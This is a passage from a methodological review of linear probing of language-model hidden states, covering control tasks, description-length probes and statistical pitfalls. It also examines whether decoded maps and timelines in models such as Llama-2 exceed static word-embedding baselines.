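Choosing the layer that scores best on the test items also raises the score. Suppose a model has 32 equally good layers whose scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.10 on average. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the effect is usually smaller, but it can matter in comparisons as close as the one between BERT and fastText on colour words. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using a fifth of the training items to choose the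 layer, then refitting the probe on all the training items and scoring the test items once.

A significance test should also repeat the fitting. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect from hidden states whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. In simulations with no real effect, a test that resampled items but kept the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that shuffled the labels and refitted the probe after each shuffle. On real models, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty in a correction for differences between the texts.

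Comparing probe accuracy between models is unfair if one model's vectors have more dimensions, because its probe then has more weights. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) found that probes for positive and negative emotion were more accurate on models with over 2,000 hidden dimensions, and took this as a sign of stronger linear structure. The extra weights could also explain the higher accuracy, as could other differences between the models.

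Barenholtz reduced each model's vectors to 300 principal components before comparing them with 300-dimensional word vectors. For Pythia-2.8B, this lowered R² for latitude only from 0.76 to 0.74, so the extra dimensions explain little of its score. But the reduction can discard information about a property that lies along directions with little variance, as birth year did in Llama-2-7B.

### What a probe can memorise

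A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising the answer for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes do this when predicting parts of speech. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model from before transformers were widely used. The probes learned from 39,832 sentences to assign each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun".

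The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, here with one or two hidden layers.

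| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three unrestricted probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the multilayer ones can memorise far more. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, because it has about 46,000 weights and a few common words make up much of any text.

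Limiting the size of the hidden layer made the multilayer probes more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not consistently help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe that partly memorises.

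This comparison also shows a weakness in the method, because accuracy on random tags depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The same linear probe's accuracy on random tags, found by subtraction, was about 71% in the first layer, 65% in the second and 76% with untrained layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

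Control tasks matter most when the same words occur in both training and test items. If each city occurs only once, a probe trained on random coordinates cannot predict those of the test cities, so it will score around zero or below on them. A good score on the test cities' real coordinates therefore requires some regularity in the vectors, though the regularity may be only that French names are associated with French words.

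### How much effort the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of data or numbers of weights. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that reflects these differences as well as accuracy. The score is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the model's vectors.

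One method, the online code, works as follows:

1. Send a small first block of labels without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far. Both sides can do this, so nobody needs to send its weights.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
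4. Repeat with larger blocks until all the labels have been sent.

This example encodes 1,000 yes-or-no labels using invented probabilities. The first 100 labels take one bit each, or 100 bits. If a probe trained on them gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the next 400 take 129 bits. If the probe trained on all 500 gives it a probability of 0.95, the last 500 take 37 bits, for a total of 266. A probe that has learned nothing after 100 labels but reaches 0.95 after 500 needs 100 + 400 + 37 = 537 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs a code about twice as long.

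The other method, the variational code, also sends the probe's weights, so a complicated probe directly lengthens the message. The two methods gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the test with real and random tags using a multilayer probe. The code lengths below are for the online method, in thousands of bits. Sending the tags without any prediction would take about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
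|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, even though the random tags need a much longer code. Eight of ten versions of the probe were more accurate on the random tags in this layer, but the random tags needed a longer code in all ten. Code length also consistently distinguished layer 1 from layer 2, while their order by accuracy changed with the probe's random starting point.

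Code length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, replacing ELMo's trained layers with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but made the code about 50% longer. A short code still does not show where the regularity comes from, because vectors that reflect only which words occur together could also produce one.

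### Anything computable from the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, challenged the whole idea of separating what a representation contains from what a probe learns. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vectors R. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so they recommend using the most accurate one available, however complex.

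By a standard theorem, processing data cannot add information. A model computes its hidden states from a sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always get different hidden states, they cannot contain less either, because one could in principle work out the sentence from them. A strong enough probe with enough training data could therefore recover anything computable from the sentence, whatever the model had learned.

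Each of the 48 states has a unique random vector, which identifies the state and therefore its latitude. In this sense the random vectors contain complete information about latitude, just as trained vectors do. But a probe fitted to the random vectors of 38 states can't predict the latitudes of the rest, because the vectors have no pattern that relates them to latitude. Mutual information does not measure whether such a pattern exists, which is what matters for the geometry of embeddings.

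Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make information easier to extract, and suggest that future work should define "ease of extraction" properly. Description length is one attempt at this, and a linear probe is a cruder one. The linear probe has a plausible justification in transformers because attention modules and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so later layers can readily use whatever is linearly decodable.

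The choice of probe should depend on the question. A simple probe is more informative for a claim about how vectors are arranged, and success on new items matters more than the total information in the vectors. A powerful probe is better for checking whether a property is missing altogether. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probes found grammatical links more accurately than the simpler ones, which suggests that a simple probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

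Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. The best possible probe for random tags is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. But people memorise words too, and doing so is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

One study measured how much hidden states add to a simple baseline by comparing a multilingual version of BERT with fastText's static embeddings in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages, and by less than 9%. For grammatical relations, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible for the true values, so the probes had not extracted all the information. The results still show how much of a high score can come from individual words. A static baseline is also important when probing for places and dates.

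### Position, dates and other stand-ins

A probe can predict a property accurately on new items while relying on something else that correlates with it. Token position is a common example, because hidden states usually carry information about position and many properties change as a text goes on.

The step-by-step solutions described earlier could easily have this problem. A state near the end of a solution comes after most of the working, so it may be more likely to produce the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying works for 10% of the states in the first half and 40% in the second. A probe that used only which half a state came from would have an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas report average AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80 for their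 two models, so a position effect of this size would explain much of their improvement over guessing.

Researchers can control for position by comparing states at the same position, or by shuffling the labels only among such states. If the real labels are still easier to predict than shuffled ones, position cannot be the whole explanation. Length, word frequency and the number of tokens in a name need similar checks.

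Sometimes a probe can score well by using visible text that correlates with the property being tested. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe classified questions as being about a time before or after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. Simple features of the prompt alone gave 94% to 95%, because the question usually mentioned a year. In predicting whether the model would answer correctly, adding the hidden state improved on the best baseline by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

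Braun describes the same fault in tests of whether a model was trained on a text. Some of these tests compare older texts with newer ones, and a classifier that never uses the model can separate them by topic and style.

### What a failed probe shows

A low score may mean that the property is absent or that the study was too small to find it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyses this problem for probes that look for social bias. In its example, an auditor tests the same model for gender information on three sets of sentences. A probe separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. In ordinary text, where about 70% of sentences contain no clue to gender, the AUC drops to 0.70. With only a hundred sentences and fewer clues, it is 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

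In their theory, a fraction α of the texts contain a clue, and these texts form two clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart. The remaining texts lie around the midpoint. The best possible AUC is then

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The three terms cover pairs of texts in which both contain a clue, one does, or neither does. Even when the clusters are very far apart, the AUC cannot exceed about 0.75 if only 30% of the texts contain a clue.

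Hai and Li also estimate the smallest fraction that a study can reliably detect with n texts:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed effects. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, they add up to 2.49. If s is 1, a study of 100 texts can detect the effect only when at least about half of them contain a clue. This minimum falls to 16% for 1,000 texts and 5% for 10,000. Hai and Li argue that when the fraction is below the minimum, the honest conclusion is "underpowered", not "unbiased".

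The formulas assume bell-shaped clusters of equal spread, but Hai and Li report that the formulas predicted how AUC changed with α across six open models and four kinds of bias. The exact thresholds do not apply to latitude or calendar order, but the relation between sample size and weak effects does.

Irrelevant dimensions also make weak effects harder to find. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) simulated a very small real effect in 10,000 examples. The more sensitive of two tests detected it 55% of the time with 8 features and 26% with 22. For the other test, the rate fell from 45% to 7%.

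The most direct way to check whether a probe can detect a property is to test it on a positive control, a property that researchers know the vectors contain. In *Before the Choice* (2026), where each hidden state has 5,376 numbers, a probe's score on such a property rose from 0.39 with about 218 training items to 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852. Failing to find some other property with 218 items would therefore have been weak evidence that it was absent. A probe that passes this check may still miss other properties that are weaker or encoded differently.

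A probe can also fail because researchers have defined the property wrongly. Lee and colleagues cite the well-known case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but identified the current player's pieces and the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A piece's color depends on the combination of whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to the current player, and a weighted sum cannot compute that combination.

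Longitude has a simpler version of this problem because, like right ascension, it jumps at the edge of the map. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a stronger match when it treated longitude as a loop. A linear probe can do this by predicting the sine and cosine of longitude instead of the angle.

Very high scores can also be uninformative. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 concepts at different stages of a model's training. The median accuracy was 0.653 before training and 0.998 at the first trained stage, which left almost no room to rise. Such scores show that the concepts are decodable, but not which layer or stage represents them best.

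### A protocol for a probing study

1. Before fitting anything, write down the model, the token position, the property, the items and the smallest effect that would matter. Choose a suitable form for the property, such as sine and cosine for anything that wraps round.
2. Group related items, such as places in one country or states from one text, and keep each group on one side of the split.
3. Fit a ridge probe on the training items. Choose λ and the layer on the validation items, then score the test items once.
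4. Report the error in natural units, such as kilometres or years, as well as R². Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups.
5. Repeat the full procedure, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels and with an untrained network. If words recur across the split, add a control task.
6. Run the same probe on simple features of the input, including position and length, and on static embeddings of the same items. Match the number of dimensions where possible.
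7. Train on a tenth, a quarter and half of the items, and compare the learning curves or code lengths.
8. If the probe fails, test it on a property known to be present, or add an artificial signal of the smallest size that would matter. If it misses that too, call the result inconclusive.
9. If the probe succeeds and beats the controls, report that the property is decodable from that layer for that kind of item. Claim that the model uses it only after an intervention.

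## Whether decoded places and dates go beyond word associations

A linear probe can predict from a language model's hidden states where a place is or when a person died. It can do the same, less accurately, from static embeddings, which reflect only which words occur together. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a transformer has learned a map or a timeline. A more informative test compares the probe's score with a static baseline, which is the score of the same kind of probe on static embeddings of the same names.

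### Geography from word counts

Researchers recovered rough maps from text well before transformers existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, studied 50 large US cities using samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Multidimensional scaling then turned the similarities between the cities' vectors into a flat map. Its correlation with the true map was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. The method does not determine which end of the map is north, because a mirror image fits the similarities equally well.

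They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet of paper. The students' average positions correlated with true longitude and latitude at about 0.8, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for the newspapers.

*Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that conventional word-vector models reproduce maps only if the city names occur together. But the loop of months described earlier remained after co-occurrences of month names were deleted. Whether the names need to occur together may therefore depend on how many other words share the relevant associations.

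A probe recovers more geographic information from word vectors than a map drawn from their similarities, because it can pick out the directions related to location. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, 2015) trained regressions on word2vec vectors to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from Freebase, a public database. Among the numerical facts about countries, the regressions predicted location best. For cities left out of training, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88. Cosine similarity between the original vectors correlated with distance at only −0.45.

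International calling codes were also easy to predict because they follow regions. Codes beginning with 2, for example, are mostly African. The regression did worse than guessing the average on numerical ISO country codes, which roughly follow the alphabet and so have little to do with how people write about countries. The errors in location also had a cultural pattern. Nauru and French Polynesia ended up in the Indian Ocean, near better-known island states such as Mauritius, and Central American countries moved towards South America.

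In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) fitted word vectors to positions on a globe and tested them on 316 cities. The median error was 1,159 km for LSA, 1,429 km for fastText and 2,116 km for a 300-dimensional GloVe trained on six billion tokens, while random placement would give about 10,000 km. Most of the extreme errors involved cities that share their name with a more famous person or thing. The vector for "Kobe" mixes the Japanese city with the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and "Bismarck" mixes the capital of North Dakota with the German chancellor.

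Early transformers did not clearly improve on this. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared word2vec with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities, measuring how much lower each probe's error was than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the error was 50% lower for word2vec, 56% lower for BERT-large and 36% to 47% lower for the other four models. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec was best, at 67%. Average errors were thousands of kilometres, so the predictions often got the continent right but little more. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, which left open whether much larger models would beat word2vec.

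### Gurnee and Tegmark's maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this on a much larger scale in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023, published at a conference in 2024). They built six datasets of names and titles, each with a location or date. The world places come from Wikipedia articles with at least 5,000 views over three years, and the historical figures are the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They fed each name or title to a model, took the hidden state at its last token, and trained a ridge probe at every layer. The models were Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Pythia with 160 million to 6.9 billion.

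| What the probe predicts | Items | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Death year of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

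The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher for larger models and much higher for Llama-2 than for Pythia, perhaps because Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units was hardly more accurate than a linear probe. Adding a question about the place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy noticeably.

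Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that these models have learned structured representations of space and time and "possess basic ingredients of a world model". But they acknowledged that a map is not a causal model of the world, and that the language model may not use it.

They also raised an objection that became central to the later debate. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, roughly perpendicular to the others, that is active for places in that country. A probe could then add up these directions, weighting each one by its country's latitude. It would place every town at the centre of its country, and the result would look like a map. But the model would represent only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned the arrangement of the countries from its training labels.

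To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time and measured proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all predictions that are closer to the place's true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was missing from the training set. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised it only from 0.129 to 0.133. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction from the middle of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned geometry, because directions that represent larger regions could produce the same result.

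*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* relies much less on labels. It defines an axis from a few seed examples and ranks other texts or names along it, without training a probe. The ranking recovers chronological and spatial order, so the order does not come only from thousands of training labels, though it could still come from word associations.

Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction. In Llama-2-7B, they fixed one such "time neuron" at various values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written, and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. They then switched off single "space neurons" and looked for the text where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron this was mainly descriptions of climate, and for another mainly sentences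 ending in "Europe". The neurons therefore seem to affect the model's predictions, but the text affected by the space neurons seems to involve broad regions and climates more than coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark dismissed earlier studies of word vectors because they covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That is a fair description of Louwerse and Zwaan's work, but Gupta and colleagues had used 1,645 cities and reported a correlation of 0.88. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own six datasets, so the size of the transformers' advantage remained unknown.

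The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) used the same places and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to fit a globe instead of a flat map. The average error was about 860 km, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The post excluded about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name. Two commenters replied that simple word statistics had long produced similar maps, and one cited Louwerse and Zwaan.

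### The same names with static embeddings

In the October 2026 version of the study, Barenholtz makes the missing comparison with static embeddings, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures and the same split into training and test items. Barenholtz first reproduces their scores for Llama-2-7B to within 0.01, then runs the same kind of probe on the static embeddings.

The simplest baseline averages the vectors of the words in a name, so it cannot separate the two meanings of "Kobe". Barenholtz therefore adds a second baseline from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns vectors for both words and Wikipedia entities. This gives the city and the basketball player different vectors, although neither vector changes with context.

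The scores below are for the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector. "Order" is the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting the average for each country or century, so it measures whether the probe places Lille north of Lyon, for example.

| Places | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Order within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
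| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

| Historical figures | R², year of death | Median error | Order within centuries |
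|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.65 | 150 years | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half of the variance. Measured by R², entity vectors match Pythia on places and do better on dates. Their score on dates is within the margin of error of Llama-2-7B's, but Llama scores clearly higher on places, by about 0.11.

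Entity vectors and Pythia have practically equal R² on places, but Pythia's median error is only half as large, so it is misleading to say that static vectors "match" Pythia without specifying R². R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia must therefore be closer for a typical place but make more very large errors, possibly because it confuses places that share a name.

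To find the words behind the static maps, Barenholtz also checked which common words are most similar to the names of places further east, west, north or south. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to American universities such as Purdue, and southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". The correlations reach 0.45, although none of these words is a coordinate. The signal does not depend on a few obvious words. GloVe's R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, and removing the 20 dimensions that best capture country names lowered each by less than 0.10.

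### How much of the score is the country

A probe can get a high R² without having found a map. Suppose that one country has towns at 46 and 48 degrees north, and another has towns at 8 and 12 degrees north. A predictor that uses only the country, and always answers 47 for the first and 10 for the second, gets an R² of 0.99. A predictor that swaps the latitudes of the two towns in each country puts both pairs in the wrong order but still gets 0.97. Almost all the variance in latitude is between the countries, so almost any prediction that gets the country right will score well.

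Predictions based only on group membership also score highly on the real data. Barenholtz tested a "group oracle" that is given the true country of each test place and predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model's in the study. An oracle given only the century in which each person died has an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

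We would also expect word associations to supply country membership, because places in one country share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbours. Similarly, people who lived in the same century share events and vocabulary.

The oracle shows only that a high R² is compatible with either sorting places by country or having a perfect map. Most of the variation in a perfect map's coordinates would also lie between countries, so the oracle does not show that the models sort places by country.

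The oracle's score on dates is near-perfect mostly because death years vary far more between centuries than within them. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with 482 for the death years of the figures with entity vectors, so the variance within centuries is only about 0.4% of the total. A guess at the middle of the right century would typically be about 25 years off, much closer than Llama's median error of 84 years. The "coarse sorting" that Barenholtz describes as Llama's advantage on dates therefore means placing people nearer to the right century, often without reaching it.

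A further calculation suggests that the probes' finer predictions are poor. Barenholtz replaced Llama's prediction for each place with its average prediction for that place's country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude, whereas it should have fallen if the probe placed towns accurately within their countries. Averaging by century similarly raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Most of the variation in predictions within a country or century is therefore error.

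### What the transformers add

Most of the transformers' advantage comes from their layers. Averaging the embedding-table rows for all the tokens in a name gives R² values of 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the averaged word vectors. The layers must therefore do more than add up the parts of the name. One plausible explanation is that they identify which place or person the name refers to, information that entity vectors already contain.

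Much of what the layers produce still overlaps with word associations. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from static embeddings to hidden states and removed the part of each hidden state that the map could predict. This removed at most a third of the variance, but lowered Llama's R² on places from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same share of the variance had almost no effect. But static embeddings and hidden states both contain information about which country a place is in, and this might account for all of the overlap.

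Barenholtz therefore removed everything in the hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country alone, and trained a new probe on what was left. R² fell to 0.01 or less, as the oracle would lead us to expect. But the new probe ordered places within countries much better than the original had:

| Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
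| Full hidden states | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and static structure removed | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

An R² near zero is consistent with a correlation of 0.55 because differences within countries make up about 4% of the variance in latitude. Even this correlation can therefore add only about 0.55² × 0.04, or 0.01, to R². Fitting the original probe put little weight on this order because separating countries could reduce its error far more.

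I think this is the study's best evidence that the transformers have learned something finer than country membership. Removing static structure eliminates part of the order within countries, but most of it remains. The removal used averaged word vectors, so a better static baseline might explain more. Repeating the procedure with entity vectors would be a fairer test.

Dates show no comparable result. With the century removed, the correlation within centuries was only 0.13 for Llama and 0.09 for Pythia. Removing the static structure as well reduced it to 0.03 for Llama and zero for Pythia. Word associations seem to account for nearly all of the order that the hidden states contain within a century.

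### Leaving out whole continents and periods

As described earlier, the probe on Pythia failed on continents left out of its training. Barenholtz ran the same test on the other representations, and a similar test on historical figures, divided into five periods with equal numbers of people. The scores below pool the predictions for all the omitted groups.

| | R², omitted continents, latitude / longitude | R², omitted periods |
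|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Entity vectors | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

For places, every representation does worse than predicting the overall average when a whole continent is held out. On random splits, their R² values are between 0.48 and 0.89, so most of that success depends on training examples from the same part of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was milder because a missing country, unlike a missing continent, usually still had neighbours in the training set, and the probe could place it somewhere between them.

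But zero is a demanding standard here, because the probe is trained without the missing continent and so has no access to the overall average. Guessing the average position of the other four continents would be systematically wrong, and would score about −0.45 if the continents had equal numbers of places and the differences between continents accounted for 80% of the variance. The longitude scores therefore give no evidence of a usable map, while some of the latitude scores may be slightly better than such a guess. The vectors could still encode a map that a linear probe cannot extend to a new continent.

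The transformers have a small advantage on dates. Only Llama and Pythia have positive scores, and both scores are low. The first and last periods require extrapolation, and all the errors for them are large. The middle periods are easier because the training set includes people from before and after. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama, 133 for Pythia and 183 for GloVe, although the probes had no training examples from that period. If a model had only a separate direction for each century, the probe would have no information about where to place a new century. Shared vocabulary between neighbouring periods could provide that information, which may be why GloVe also does reasonably well.

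### Two readings of the remaining advantage

On one reading, transformers learn word associations as word vectors do, but better. They have more training text, can identify what a name refers to, and have room for more detailed associations. A model that links a French town with its region, its river and the nearest large city would get the order of places within France partly right without anything like a coordinate system. The poor results on new continents fit this reading well.

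On the other reading, the layers turn these associations into a different kind of representation, in which positions are comparable across countries. This could explain the smaller errors and the order that remains within countries after static structure is removed. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest an in-between possibility, in which a location is a weighted combination of reference points, such as regions and cities, arranged in a hierarchy. Such a system could predict locations precisely near familiar reference points and still fail on a new continent.

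Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models, and acknowledges that the comparison cannot distinguish between these readings. The comparison favors the entity vectors, because they come with each place or person already identified, while a transformer has to infer the identity from the name. Wikipedia2Vec also learns from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. The entity vectors show that fixed associations can be enough for a high score once the identity is known, but not that a transformer gets its score the same way.

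Other limits could bias the results in different directions. Averaging word vectors ignores word order and probably understates what word statistics can provide. The removals are linear, so they could miss nonlinear overlap. All the models also score higher on places and people that have an entity vector. Llama's R² on places is about 0.90 with one and 0.70 without. The largest transformer in the study has seven billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark's best scores came from a model ten times that size.

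The amount of training text also complicates the comparison. Llama-2 learned from about two trillion tokens, far more than Wikipedia contains. In the tests by Konkol and colleagues, GloVe's average error fell from 2,604 km with six billion tokens to 2,044 km with 840 billion, although the type of text also mattered. Some of Llama's advantage over the entity vectors may therefore come from more text rather than its layers. Training a static model and a transformer on the same text would help separate the two effects.

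Barenholtz proposes that researchers report static baselines alongside every probing result and say whether the transformer's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure. The most useful test items would be those where word associations lead to the wrong answer, such as a Texas town with a French name, accompanied by a description that places it in Texas. If the probe's prediction follows the description instead of the name's associations, a static vector for the name cannot explain it.

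### The same baseline for emotions and pain

Barenholtz also applied the baseline to emotions and pain. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used stories that do not name the emotion to find representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model from Anthropic. Those stories are not public, but on similar ones, averaged word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, that separates descriptions of pain from control sentences with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. The direction also separated pain from intense positive experiences in all 25 models, but the AUCs for word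 vectors fell to 0.66 to 0.71 on that task. Much of the evidence from decoding therefore reflects vocabulary. Both studies also report that changing a model's hidden states along these directions changes its behavior, which a static baseline cannot test.

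## How structure depends on training time and model size

A transformer's vectors start out random, so all the structure in them forms during training. Researchers can follow how it forms in models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). They can also compare models of different sizes to see which parts of the structure depend on size.

### Word meanings settle early

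Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked the embedding tables of Pythia-12B across 153 checkpoints and OLMo-7B across 186. Neither model is small, at 12 and 7 billion parameters, but both are useful because their developers published checkpoints from the whole of training.

Papadimitriou and Prince used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between word vectors with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories. In Pythia, the match with one set of human ratings was close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps. The match with parts of speech and verb classes peaked about 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level. The results for OLMo were similar, except that the match with parts of speech kept rising.

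The final embeddings also distinguished similar words, such as "car" and "truck", from words that are only related, such as "car" and "road". Pythia's distances correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity and 0.21 with ratings of relatedness. For GloVe, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50.

The embeddings of less common words kept traces of their random starting values. A word's row in the embedding table receives a training signal only when the word appears in the current batch of text, so rare words' rows receive fewer of them. Papadimitriou and Prince split the 1,000 most common words into ten groups and compared the distances within each group at the start and end of training. Only the hundred most common words had lost all correlation with their starting arrangement. Part of the geometry of most words would therefore be different in a model with a different random start.

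The vectors kept moving long after their match with human ratings had stabilized. From step 20,000 on, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Words of similar frequency also moved steadily closer together.

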